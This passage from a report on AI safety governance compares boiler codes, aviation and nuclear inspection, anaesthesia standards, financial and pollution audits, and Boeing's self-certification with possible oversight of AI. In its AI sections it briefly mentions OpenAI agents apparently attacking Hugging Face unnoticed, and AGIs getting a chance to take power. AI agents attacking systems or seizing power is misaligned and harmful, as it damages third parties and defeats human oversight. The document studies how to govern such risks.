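Massachusetts soon adopted rules for boilers. According to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a five-person board drafted a short set that limited pressure and specified how plugs and rivets had to perform. Other states wrote their own rules, and a manufacturer who sold across the country had to satisfy all of them. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* quotes a campaigner for uniform laws who had seen a boiler with 22 different stamps.

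ASME formed a committee in 1911 to write a single code for boilers. Its members included boiler makers, a steel producer, professors and an insurance engineer. Some manufacturers still opposed any limit on pressure, and one accused the society of propaganda for state control. The first edition, 114 pages long, came out in 1915. ASME could not make anyone follow the code, but it reports that 49 states and every Canadian province have since written parts of it into law.

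In 1919 the officials who enforced these laws founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors. The system they built works as follows:

1. A manufacturer builds a boiler to the ASME code.
2. An inspector who holds the board's commission, which requires training, experience and an exam, checks that the boiler meets the code.
3. The manufacturer stamps the boiler and registers it with the board.
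4. Commissioned inspectors examine it again in service and after major repairs, which accredited firms carry out.

Boiler inspectors often work for insurers, but the state can still disqualify them. Draft rules from the Massachusetts Board of Boiler Rules' *522 CMR* define an authorised inspector as an employee of an authorised insurance company. A Maryland law in the Maryland State Archives allowed the chief inspector to revoke an inspector's commission for incompetence or for deliberately falsifying a report, with a right of appeal.

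Boilers and other pressure vessels killed 127 people in North America in the ten years to about 2001, according to ACHR News' *Boiler Accident Reports*. That is just under 13 a year, compared with 383 deaths in the United States in 1905. The code and its inspectors probably account for much of the decline, but welding, X-ray examination and automatic controls arrived in the same period, and electric motors replaced many small steam engines.

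### Aviation

Boiler inspectors mostly looked for faults in metal. Aviation also had to learn from mistakes that crews had good reason to hide.

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard the warning. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, then set up a scheme for reporting such mistakes. Pilots distrusted it because the FAA could also suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA began to collect the reports instead.

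A pilot, controller or mechanic writes to NASA about what went wrong. Analysts may call for details, then remove everything that could identify the person and send out a warning if the hazard is urgent. In return, the FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional breach if the person reports it within ten days and it involved no accident or crime.

Congress applied similar reasoning to crash investigations. The National Transportation Safety Board once belonged to the same government department as the FAA, but since 1975 it has been fully independent so that it can criticise the regulator. Its staff lead each inquiry, with technical help from the airline, the manufacturer and the unions, and then publish a probable cause and recommendations. The board cannot compel anyone to follow its recommendations, but the FAA must reply formally. Courts may not use the board's conclusions as evidence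 in a suit for damages, so companies can cooperate more easily.

Another accident changed how crews work together. In December 1978 a United captain near Portland, Oregon, became so absorbed in a landing-gear fault that the aircraft ran out of fuel, and ten people died. His colleagues had known that fuel was low but did not press the point. After a NASA workshop the following year, United began to teach what became known as crew resource management, which trains captains to invite criticism and junior officers to insist when they see a danger. *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, 1999) reports that the training changes attitudes and behaviour in the cockpit, but that crashes are too rare to show directly whether it saves lives.

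In aviation, licensed individuals carry much of the responsibility for routine work. Before an aircraft can fly again after maintenance, a qualified mechanic has to sign its records, and the FAA can take away the licence of a mechanic who signs falsely. The FAA also lets some of the manufacturers' employees approve parts of a design, an arrangement that drew heavy criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed.

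Worldwide, an airline passenger's risk of death fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022 (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024, *Airline safety*). Flight simulators, collision warnings and more reliable jet engines contributed. Institutions also deserve credit, because investigations often led to the devices. After the Virginia crash, for example, the FAA made airlines install equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground.

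### Nuclear power

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor core melted. Nobody at the plant died. Eighteen months earlier a similar valve had stuck at another company's plant in Ohio. The operators there noticed in time but, as with the Virginia crash, no clear warning reached the company that needed it.

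Within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident, the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The standard account is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) by the political scientist Joseph Rees. The title refers to the companies' belief that one more serious accident, at any plant, could end the whole industry, which gave each company a reason to care how well the others ran their reactors.

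INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes engineers from other companies, who know the work and can recognise excuses. They watch operators and maintenance crews for about two weeks, compare what they see with INPO's written objectives, and report privately to the company. INPO also gives the plant an overall grade. At an annual meeting, its president tells the chief executives how the plants compare, so a chief executive whose plant is badly run may be embarrassed in front of his peers. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and uses the grades in setting premiums.

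In Rees's view, this pressure among chief executives explains much of INPO's influence, but it worked because a government regulator backed it. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed it in 1987.

Three Mile Island killed no one, so the improvement has to be measured by something other than deaths. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Over roughly the same period, American plants went from producing 56% of their maximum possible output to almost 90%. These gains were not all due to INPO, because after the accident the regulator also demanded better training, redesigned control rooms and new emergency procedures, and operators gained years of experience with the same reactors. INPO keeps its plant reports confidential, which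 probably makes staff more candid but prevents outsiders from checking how well the inspections work.

### Anaesthesia

A patient under general anaesthetic may be unable to breathe unaided, and a few minutes without oxygen can cause brain damage or death. *A Study of the Deaths Associated with Anesthesia and Surgery* (Beecher and Todd, 1954) examined about 600,000 operations at ten American hospitals and found that anaesthesia caused or contributed to one death in every 1,560. For *Preventable Anesthesia Mishaps* (1978), Cooper and colleagues used a method from aviation, asking anaesthetists to describe errors and near misses. Human error was the main factor in 82% of the 359 incidents they collected, typically because someone failed to notice that a breathing tube had come loose.

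Doctors had long known about deaths under anaesthesia. In 1982 a national television programme told the public about them, while lawsuits were driving up the price of anaesthetists' insurance. In 1985 the American Society of Anesthesiologists started a study in which practising anaesthetists read insurers' files on closed claims to work out what had gone wrong. *Role of Monitoring Devices in Prevention of Anesthetic Mishaps* (Tinker et al., 1989) used these files to report on 1,097 cases, and the reviewers thought additional monitors would have prevented the injury in just under a third of them. The reviewers knew how each case had ended, which tends to make an accident look more preventable than it was.

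Harvard's nine teaching hospitals, which shared an insurer, had meanwhile reviewed their own claims, and in 1985 they adopted minimum standards. An anaesthetist had to stay in the room throughout the operation, check blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, monitor breathing and circulation continuously, and use an alarm that would sound if the breathing tube came loose. The national society adopted similar standards in 1986. The society had no inspectors, but a doctor who ignored the standards now risked trouble with the hospital and would find it harder to defend a lawsuit.

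The results at Harvard looked impressive, but they involved too few accidents to prove much. *Prevention of Intraoperative Anesthesia Accidents and Related Severe Injury through Safety Monitoring* (Eichhorn, 1989) reported ten serious accidents among 757,000 relatively healthy patients before the standards and one among 244,000 afterwards. Even if the risk had not changed, there would be about a one-in-five chance that no more than one of the eleven accidents fell in the later period.

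New monitors came into use at the same time, especially the pulse oximeter, a clip on the finger that measures oxygen in the blood. The Harvard standards at first encouraged its use without requiring it. *Randomized Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry in 20,802 Patients* (Moller et al., 1993) found that doctors with the device detected far more cases of low oxygen, but their patients had no fewer deaths or serious complications. But deaths from anaesthesia are so rare that even a trial this large could have missed a benefit.

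Another reason for caution about the effect of the Harvard standards is that much of the long-term decline in anaesthetic deaths seems to have come before them, through better drugs, equipment and training. *Perioperative and anaesthetic-related mortality in developed and developing countries* (Bainbridge and colleagues, 2012) combined studies from many countries and found that deaths due solely to anaesthesia fell from 357 per million operations before the 1970s to 52 in the 1970s and 1980s, and then to 34.

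### How long did it take?

The dates below are partly a matter of judgement, especially the year in which each system began to work well.

| Technology | First serious accidents | Event that prompted action | Working system | Years from first accidents | Years from that event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American steamboat boilers | 1816 | 1838, *Moselle* explosion | 1852, federal inspection | 36 | 14 |
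| American factory boilers | 1850s | 1905, Brockton explosion | 1915, ASME code | about 60 | 10 |
| American aviation | 1908, first passenger death | 1974, TWA Flight 514 | 1976, independent investigation and NASA reporting | 68 | 2 |
| American nuclear power | 1961, three deaths at an army reactor | 1979, Three Mile Island | about 1985, INPO inspection and grading | 24 | 6 |
| Anaesthesia | 1848, first recorded death under chloroform | 1982, television programme | 1986, American national standards | 138 | 4 |

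In every case, decades passed before one event made the danger hard to ignore, and a working system then followed within 14 years. People had often started working on safety before that event. Insurers had been inspecting boilers for 39 years when a boiler exploded at Brockton, and Cooper had already studied anaesthetists' errors when the television programme aired.

The successful systems shared several features. Someone collected reports of failures from many organisations, including failures that hurt nobody, and passed on the lessons. The requirements were specific enough for an outsider to check. Someone could penalise carelessness by refusing insurance, withholding an approval stamp or suspending a licence, and the government usually backed private bodies that lacked this power. Many of the people who did or paid for the checking would themselves lose from an accident.

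These efforts needed few specialists. In 1924 the National Board had 338 commissioned inspectors, and INPO has run on a few hundred staff. That was enough because pilots, mechanics, reactor operators and anaesthetists did most of the daily safety work as part of their ordinary jobs. An established profession led the reform only in anaesthesia. In the other cases, insurers, companies and governments did more.

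### Does the comparison hold for AI?

Boiler explosions were obvious, and hundreds of them could be compared. AI failures can be much harder to notice. For a week after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible. Developers also replace their models within months, so the lessons of one accident may not apply to the next model.

The older technologies also had the advantage that people came to understand them physically, though with boilers this took a long time. In the 1830s, researchers at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that water inside a boiler split into explosive gases. Only 500 separate copies of their report came out, and people remained confused about the causes of explosions for years. The inspectors of 1852 could still do useful work because the pressure test did not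 require a full understanding of why boilers exploded. A boiler that holds at one and a half times its working pressure will probably hold in normal use.

AI has no equivalent of that test because it has no single quantity, like pressure, that a tester can raise above its normal level to leave a margin of safety. A model can also behave very differently in two settings, as OpenAI's model did with and without ChatGPT's software and instructions, so good behaviour in one is weak evidence of good behaviour in the other.

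Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has argued that AI developers should adopt the safety practices of other engineering fields. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* is a reply by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who used to work at an engineering firm. Some of his former colleagues there built a sensor package for a spacecraft that flew into the sun's outer atmosphere, where it had to work the first time. Such engineers first specify exactly what the device must do and the conditions it will face. They then model how it works and test it under heat, vibration and radiation. They compare every measurement with the model's predictions, because a mismatch can reveal something they have not understood, even when the device passes the test.

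Byrnes argues that nobody can specify in advance what an artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do, where AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. If someone asked an AGI to found and run a company as successful as Amazon, its value would lie in having ideas that nobody has had yet. Byrnes still thinks that only the older engineering methods offer any hope of making AGIs behave well the first time they have a chance to take power permanently, which will come without a rehearsal. He admits that he does not know how to apply those methods to AGI.

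Several readers replied that the task was smaller than Byrnes made it sound. One pointed to Leveson's later work, in which engineers specify only the outcomes to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them. Byrnes had already answered that nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI will obey even a rule like "don't break the law". Another reader suggested making AI extremely reliable at narrow tasks. Byrnes compared this to testing a car on a dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain.

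A third reader proposed having many AI systems check one another, much as good institutions get reliable results from unreliable people. This works only if the systems don't tend to fail together, which OpenAI's agents did in July.

The older methods fit today's models better than the future systems Byrnes is writing about. One of his readers pointed out that developers already write long descriptions of how a model should behave. Outsiders can test models against these descriptions. Byrnes's argument gives a reason to expect such tests to become less reliable as models take on more open-ended work.

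Writers on AI cite nuclear power more often than any other precedent. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on it. The writers acknowledge large differences: software is harder to monitor than uranium, private companies lead the field, AI changes faster, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful, partly because it helps to show which policies would fail. The review left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so it cannot show how many scholars find the comparison unhelpful.

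Stafford and colleagues (2022) model a technology race in which spending on safety can increase the danger, because it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner. Something similar may have happened with boilers. According to ASME, a typical engine ran at 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 and at 80 in 1890, so users turned some of the improvement in boilers into extra power rather than extra safety.

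The works on domestic regulation are fairly optimistic. Some propose requiring AI developers to show, as nuclear operators must, that their activities keep certain risks below a preset limit. Another recommends that developers decide beforehand which events they will have to report. Such a list could have helped OpenAI's staff judge the warning signs they saw in May 2026.

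## When has professional self-government failed, and what repaired it?

Private inspectors and professional bodies helped make boilers, reactors and anaesthesia safer, usually with government backing. Other industries and occupations have regulated themselves much less effectively. Accountants were paid by the companies they audited, chemical manufacturers signed a code with no penalties, Boeing certified much of its own aircraft, and American software engineers never became a licensed profession.

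### Auditors who depend on their clients

McGregor models AI audits on financial audits, which failed badly at Enron, an energy trading company. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits by almost $600 million since 1997. It had moved debts and losses into partnerships that it left out of its accounts. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had approved the accounts every year.

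Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million from consulting and other work. In February 2001 its partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client, noted that fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. When Carl Bass, one of the firm's technical specialists, objected to Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account.

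Accountancy had everything on Wilensky's list, including schools, an association, state licences and a code of ethics. The large firms also reviewed one another's work, under a board the profession paid for. Deloitte gave Andersen a clean review about a month after Enron's bankruptcy, when Andersen's staff had already shredded large numbers of Enron documents. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing remained of the firm.

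In July 2002, Congress ended self-regulation for the auditors of listed companies by passing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit corporation that answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The board registers audit firms and writes the standards for their work. It inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years, and it can fine or bar them. The Act also stops auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and it requires that directors independent of management choose the auditor.

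However, the client still pays the auditor. Three former SEC chairmen wanted to require companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

Inspection seems to have helped anyway. Some foreign governments have refused to let the board inspect audit firms in their countries. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) studied foreign companies listed in the United States and found that auditors the board could inspect were more likely than those it could not to warn that a client might fail and to report weak financial controls.

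In 2023 the board's inspectors still judged that auditors had too little evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits examined, though inspectors deliberately choose risky ones. Between 2015 and 2017, people at the accountancy firm KPMG cheated by obtaining the board's confidential lists of audits it planned to inspect and improving the files beforehand. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million. The board's own future is also insecure. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and give its work to the SEC, although the Senate dropped the proposal.

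### An experiment with pollution auditors

Sarbanes-Oxley left auditors partly dependent on their clients. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to test what happens when auditors don't depend on their clients at all.

Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while the measurements for a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently were not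 taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers picked about half of them at random for a new system:

1. Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned to it at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings.
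4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants carried on as before. Towards the end, the same engineers also took readings at some of those plants without telling the auditors in advance.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers' readings showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings were just below the limit, probably because a narrow pass attracts less attention than a very low figure. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings. The new system cut false reports by about 80%.

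Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new one. The new system had therefore not simply attracted more honest people.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, where the regulator imposed its harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The 0.21 figure depends partly on extremely high readings at a few plants in the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine, because the plants had a record of violations. Even so, the evidence that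 auditors became more honest is stronger than the evidence that pollution fell.

The changes were all introduced together, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much each contributed. The bonuses for accuracy probably helped, because reported pollution jumped when they began. Gujarat's existing three-year limit had clearly not been enough, which is a reason to doubt that regular changes of audit firm would have fixed American accounting. A new auditor who also needs to please clients has much the same incentives as the old one.

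Honest reports also help only if someone acts on them. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants, so plant owners had reason to fear a bad report.

The regulator made random assignment of auditors compulsory in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that India's national rules of 2025 also provide for random assignment. However, Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the rules do not mention the conflict of interest created by how auditors are paid. Some proposals for AI audits would also have a neutral body assign the auditors.

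### A code without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association started a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

Members had to adopt ten principles and more than 100 management practices. A company had to work continually to reduce its waste, for example, but could decide by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members for persistent violations but had never done so by 2000.

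Some scholars expected such a programme to work anyway, because executives would feel ashamed in front of their peers, adopt new values and learn from better-run companies. Others expected companies to join for the reputation and do little. King and Lenox tested these predictions in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, using emissions records for 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. The facilities belonged to about 1,500 firms, including some that never joined. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with what was normal for its size and type of product.

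Firms that polluted more than normal for their line of business were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members by this measure. In absolute terms, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 among members.

The evidence that Responsible Care made members worse is weaker. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, the gap in relative performance was no longer statistically significant. Companies also reported their own emissions, and members may have done so more fully. But a large improvement among members should have left some sign in the data.

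King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a "smoke screen", making good and bad companies look alike to outsiders. They contrast this with nuclear power, where INPO could reveal its findings to a regulator that could shut down a plant. They conclude that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can examine companies and impose penalties.

The industry later brought in outsiders to check its members. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of Responsible Care responded to the criticism by saying that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. From 2005, all members had to obtain third-party certification.

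Certification does not seem to have worked either. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no clear average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. A likely reason is that companies hired their own certifiers, who mainly checked whether the company had the right management system. The White House accord of September 2026 also promises independent audits, so its value will depend on what the auditors examine and who chooses them.

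### A manufacturer that certified its own aircraft

Responsible Care went beyond what the law required. At Boeing, the company's own employees did much of the checking that the law did require.

Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a single sensor gave false readings, and software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Boeing originally designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres. It later extended the software to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far, but two of its technical pilots concealed the change from the FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn. The manuals did not mention MCAS. Boeing admitted the deception in 2021 and agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge.

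Some employees of aircraft manufacturers approve parts of a design on the FAA's behalf. The FAA once appointed these employees and dealt with them directly, but under the arrangement in force when Boeing developed the 737 MAX, Boeing's managers selected and supervised them. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated nearly nine-tenths of the aircraft's certification plans to Boeing. In a company survey that year, 39% of these employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by a committee of the House of Representatives, describes several occasions when these employees knew of a problem and the FAA did not hear about it.

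Delegation was only part of the failure. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came about three months later.

Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it, and managers who pressure them can be fined. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about safety-critical systems such as MCAS. The agency had already taken back the final inspection of each new MAX.

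Boeing still had safety problems after these changes. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. The next month, a group of experts reported that some Boeing employees still feared retaliation for raising safety concerns. After the blowout, the FAA limited production and sent more inspectors into the factories.

The FAA could not easily take back all the work it had delegated. In March 2019 its acting head told the Senate that doing so would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The agency had an interest in defending delegation, but the figure supports McGregor's view that outside checking can require many people. AI regulators could face a similar shortage, since many of the people who best understand a frontier model work for its developer.

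### The software engineers who never got a licence

A licensed engineer who approves something unsafe can lose the right to practise. In June 1998 Texas became the first American state to recognise software engineering as a licensable branch of engineering. No software examination existed, so the state's engineering board began by licensing people with long experience and good references.

Two large computing societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, were then working together to turn software engineering into a profession. They had written a code of ethics, had begun to define what a software engineer should know, and were advising Texas on an examination. In May 1999 the ACM's council came out against licensing and withdrew from that work.

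The council considered licensing premature and thought it would not make software more reliable. Experts did not yet agree on which methods produced safe software, so an examination could not show who was able to write it. A licence might therefore give the public false confidence. Candidates would also have had to pass a general engineering examination covering subjects such as thermodynamics, which most programmers had never studied. An ACM task force led by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, the historian of boiler explosions, opposed licensing even for people working on safety-critical software.

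The IEEE Computer Society carried on, and a national exam began in 2013. Only 81 people had taken it by March 2018, when the national council of engineering boards announced that the exam would end. The last sitting was in April 2019.

Few people had any reason to take the licensing exam, because most states let engineers work without a licence on their own employer's products, which covers most programmers. The poor turnout is therefore weak evidence of whether the ACM was right, since there was never a large group of licensed software engineers to compare with the rest.

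A licence for programmers might not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes, either. The plane's MCAS flight-control software did what its specification required, and the fatal mistakes were in the design of the wider system. To prevent them, a licensed engineer would have needed authority over the whole design, in a role something like the "AI Architect" that Ní Fhaoláin and Hines propose.

### Does a code of ethics change decisions?

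Even without licensing, the ACM had a code of ethics, which it revised in 2018. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether reading the code affected ethical decisions. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just become lead developer at a company. Roughly half, chosen at random, read a short version of the code and were told it was the backbone of the company's culture. The others were told only that the company had strong ethical standards.

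Everyone then read 11 short dilemmas and chose between two actions or said they were unsure. One was based on Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that reduced a diesel car's pollution only when it detected an official test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code chose to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not. In another dilemma, 5 of the 49 and 6 of the 56 chose to copy company data to a personal drive. Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 dilemmas, among either students or professionals.

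The experiment had only about 50 professionals in each group, too few to rule out a useful effect, and could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. The comparison was also weak because both groups had heard that the company cared about ethics. The answers show only what people said they would do. McNamara and colleagues cite experiments in other fields in which codes reduced unethical choices, along with others that found no effect.

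They included the Volkswagen dilemma partly to see whether knowing about a real scandal affects decisions, and here they did find a difference. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal chose to write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 did. Students who follow such news may differ in other ways, but accounts of real accidents could teach ethics better than a list of principles.

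### Does AI lack what medicine has?

By 2019 at least 84 organisations and partnerships had published principles for AI, many of them similar to the principles of medical ethics. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford argues that such principles work in medicine because of four things that AI development lacks.

Doctors and patients share an aim, the patient's health, and doctors have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the patient's interests first, but AI companies owe their main duty to shareholders. Medicine's long professional history has given it a detailed idea of what a good doctor does. Hospitals use tested methods, such as ethics committees, to turn principles into daily practice. A doctor who behaves badly can lose the right to work, whereas a programmer expelled by the Association for Computing Machinery can go straight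 back to work.

The lack of practical methods is the problem that has changed most since 2019. Mittelstadt complained that words such as "fairness" and "dignity" were too vague to guide anyone. Developers now publish descriptions of model behaviour that are at least specific enough to test.

The law has also changed since Mittelstadt wrote, when there was no general legal framework for AI. European law now imposes safety duties on developers of the most capable models, with fines for violations. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Their directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, but only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, so this duty falls well short of a doctor's duty to a patient.

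His point about individuals still holds almost completely. In *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*, Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022) ask who could be held to ethical standards when programming is not a regulated occupation. They want more regulation of the industry and its developers. Penalties seem to matter, since Mittelstadt cites a review of many studies which found that a code reduced unethical behaviour only when the organisation enforced it and made it part of its culture.

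His argument is about everyone who develops AI, and it applies less well to a profession devoted to safety. People who test models for dangerous behaviour share a clearer aim than AI developers as a whole. Unlike doctors, though, they have no patients. The public benefits from their work, but a developer usually pays for it.

Medicine also looks better in this comparison than it should. Mittelstadt acknowledges that some of medicine's strongest rules came after abuses. The Nuremberg Code followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and a 1974 American law followed the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

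A mature profession can also be lenient with its members. The British family doctor Harold Shipman killed about 250 of his patients. The General Medical Council, which doctors then dominated, learned in 1976 that he had forged prescriptions to obtain drugs for himself, but let him keep practising. Nobody could have foreseen the murders from that offence, but *Safeguarding Patients* (2004), a report of the official inquiry, concluded that the council had been too ready to protect doctors. Since 2009, half the council's members have come from outside medicine, and doctors no longer elect the other half.

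### Pay, assignment, sanctions and rechecking

The table compares how the checking worked in each system.

| System | Who chose the checker | Who paid | Penalty for bad checking | Independent recheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American audits before 2002 | Client | Client | Loss of licence, lawsuits | Review by another large firm |
| American audits since 2002 | Client's independent directors | Client | Fines or a ban from the board | Board inspects a sample of audits |
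| Gujarat, old system | Plant | Plant | Loss of certificate | Almost none |
| Gujarat, new system | Researchers, at random | Central fund | Lower pay in the second year | Engineers repeat a fifth of readings |
| Responsible Care before certification | Company assessed itself | Company | None in practice | None |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing | Boeing | Loss of FAA approval | FAA reviewed the part it had not delegated |

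Bad checking was common where companies chose and paid their own checkers. American audits since 2002 suggest that regular inspection can offset some of this, even when the client still pays. A severe penalty seems to do little by itself, since auditors in Gujarat's old system had little to fear as long as nobody repeated their measurements. In the new system, reporting improved in the first year, before the researchers had announced any reward or penalty for accuracy. Assigning auditors to companies, guaranteeing their pay and rechecking their measurements may therefore achieve much of the improvement without heavy punishment, though some auditors probably expected to lose future work if the engineers caught them misreporting.

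What the second checker examines also matters. Deloitte reviewed Andersen's procedures, and the certifiers of Responsible Care reviewed management systems. The accounting board examines audit files, and KPMG's staff could improve those files once they knew which ones the board would ask for. The engineers in Gujarat took fresh samples from the chimney or the waste pipe, so an auditor could not hide a false reading by tidying the paperwork. The equivalent in AI would be to rerun some of an auditor's tests on the model itself, which requires access that developers do not always give. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, for example, it could not run the model that had led the attack.

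## What technical standards does AI safety have, and what are they missing?

The engineers in Gujarat could catch false readings because the law limited soot and dust and there was an agreed way to measure them. An AI auditor often has neither. Standards bodies, governments and companies have made more progress in defining how a developer should manage its work than what a model must not do.

### From a hazard to a test

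People who write a safety standard start with a hazard and turn it into something an outsider can check. For a boiler, the steps are:

1. Identify the hazard, which is that the shell may burst under pressure.
2. State a requirement. The shell must hold more pressure than it will meet in use.
3. Choose a test method. An inspector fills the boiler with water and pumps up the pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a weak shell leaks or splits without exploding.
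4. Set a threshold, such as the one and a half times working pressure in the American law of 1852.
5. Decide who checks that a boiler conforms, and how often.

This works because engineers know how the test relates to the danger. In a thin cylinder, the stress that pulls the shell apart is *pr/t*, where *p* is the pressure, *r* the radius and *t* the wall thickness. A boiler with a radius of half a metre and a 10-millimetre wall, working at 1 megapascal (about ten times atmospheric pressure), has a stress of 50 megapascals. The test raises that to 75, and boiler steel typically breaks at 400 or more. The formula assumes sound metal, so it can still be wrong for a shell with a hidden crack like the one at Brockton.

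One hazard is that a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. A standard might require that the model not make this much easier, but people can disagree about how much is too much. Testers cannot let volunteers build a weapon, so they use substitutes such as virology questions or harmless laboratory tasks. No formula connects scores on those tasks to the chance of an attack, which makes any threshold largely a guess. Checking conformity is also hard, because the developer may change the model or the software around it a week after the test.

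### Managing the work or measuring the result

A management standard describes what an organisation has to do, while a performance standard describes what its product has to achieve. The main management standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. A company that wants a certificate must write an AI policy, make named people responsible for it, and assess how its systems could affect individuals and society. It must also consider a list of 38 controls and justify any it leaves out, audit itself, and correct any problems it finds. An outside body checks all this and returns every year. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025.

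A management-system standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 could have helped OpenAI in July 2026, when staff lacked clear rules on who should stop a test. But ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on the risk a model may pose, so a reckless company could pass if it kept good records. Certifiers in the chemical industry also checked management systems, with no clear effect on emissions or accidents.

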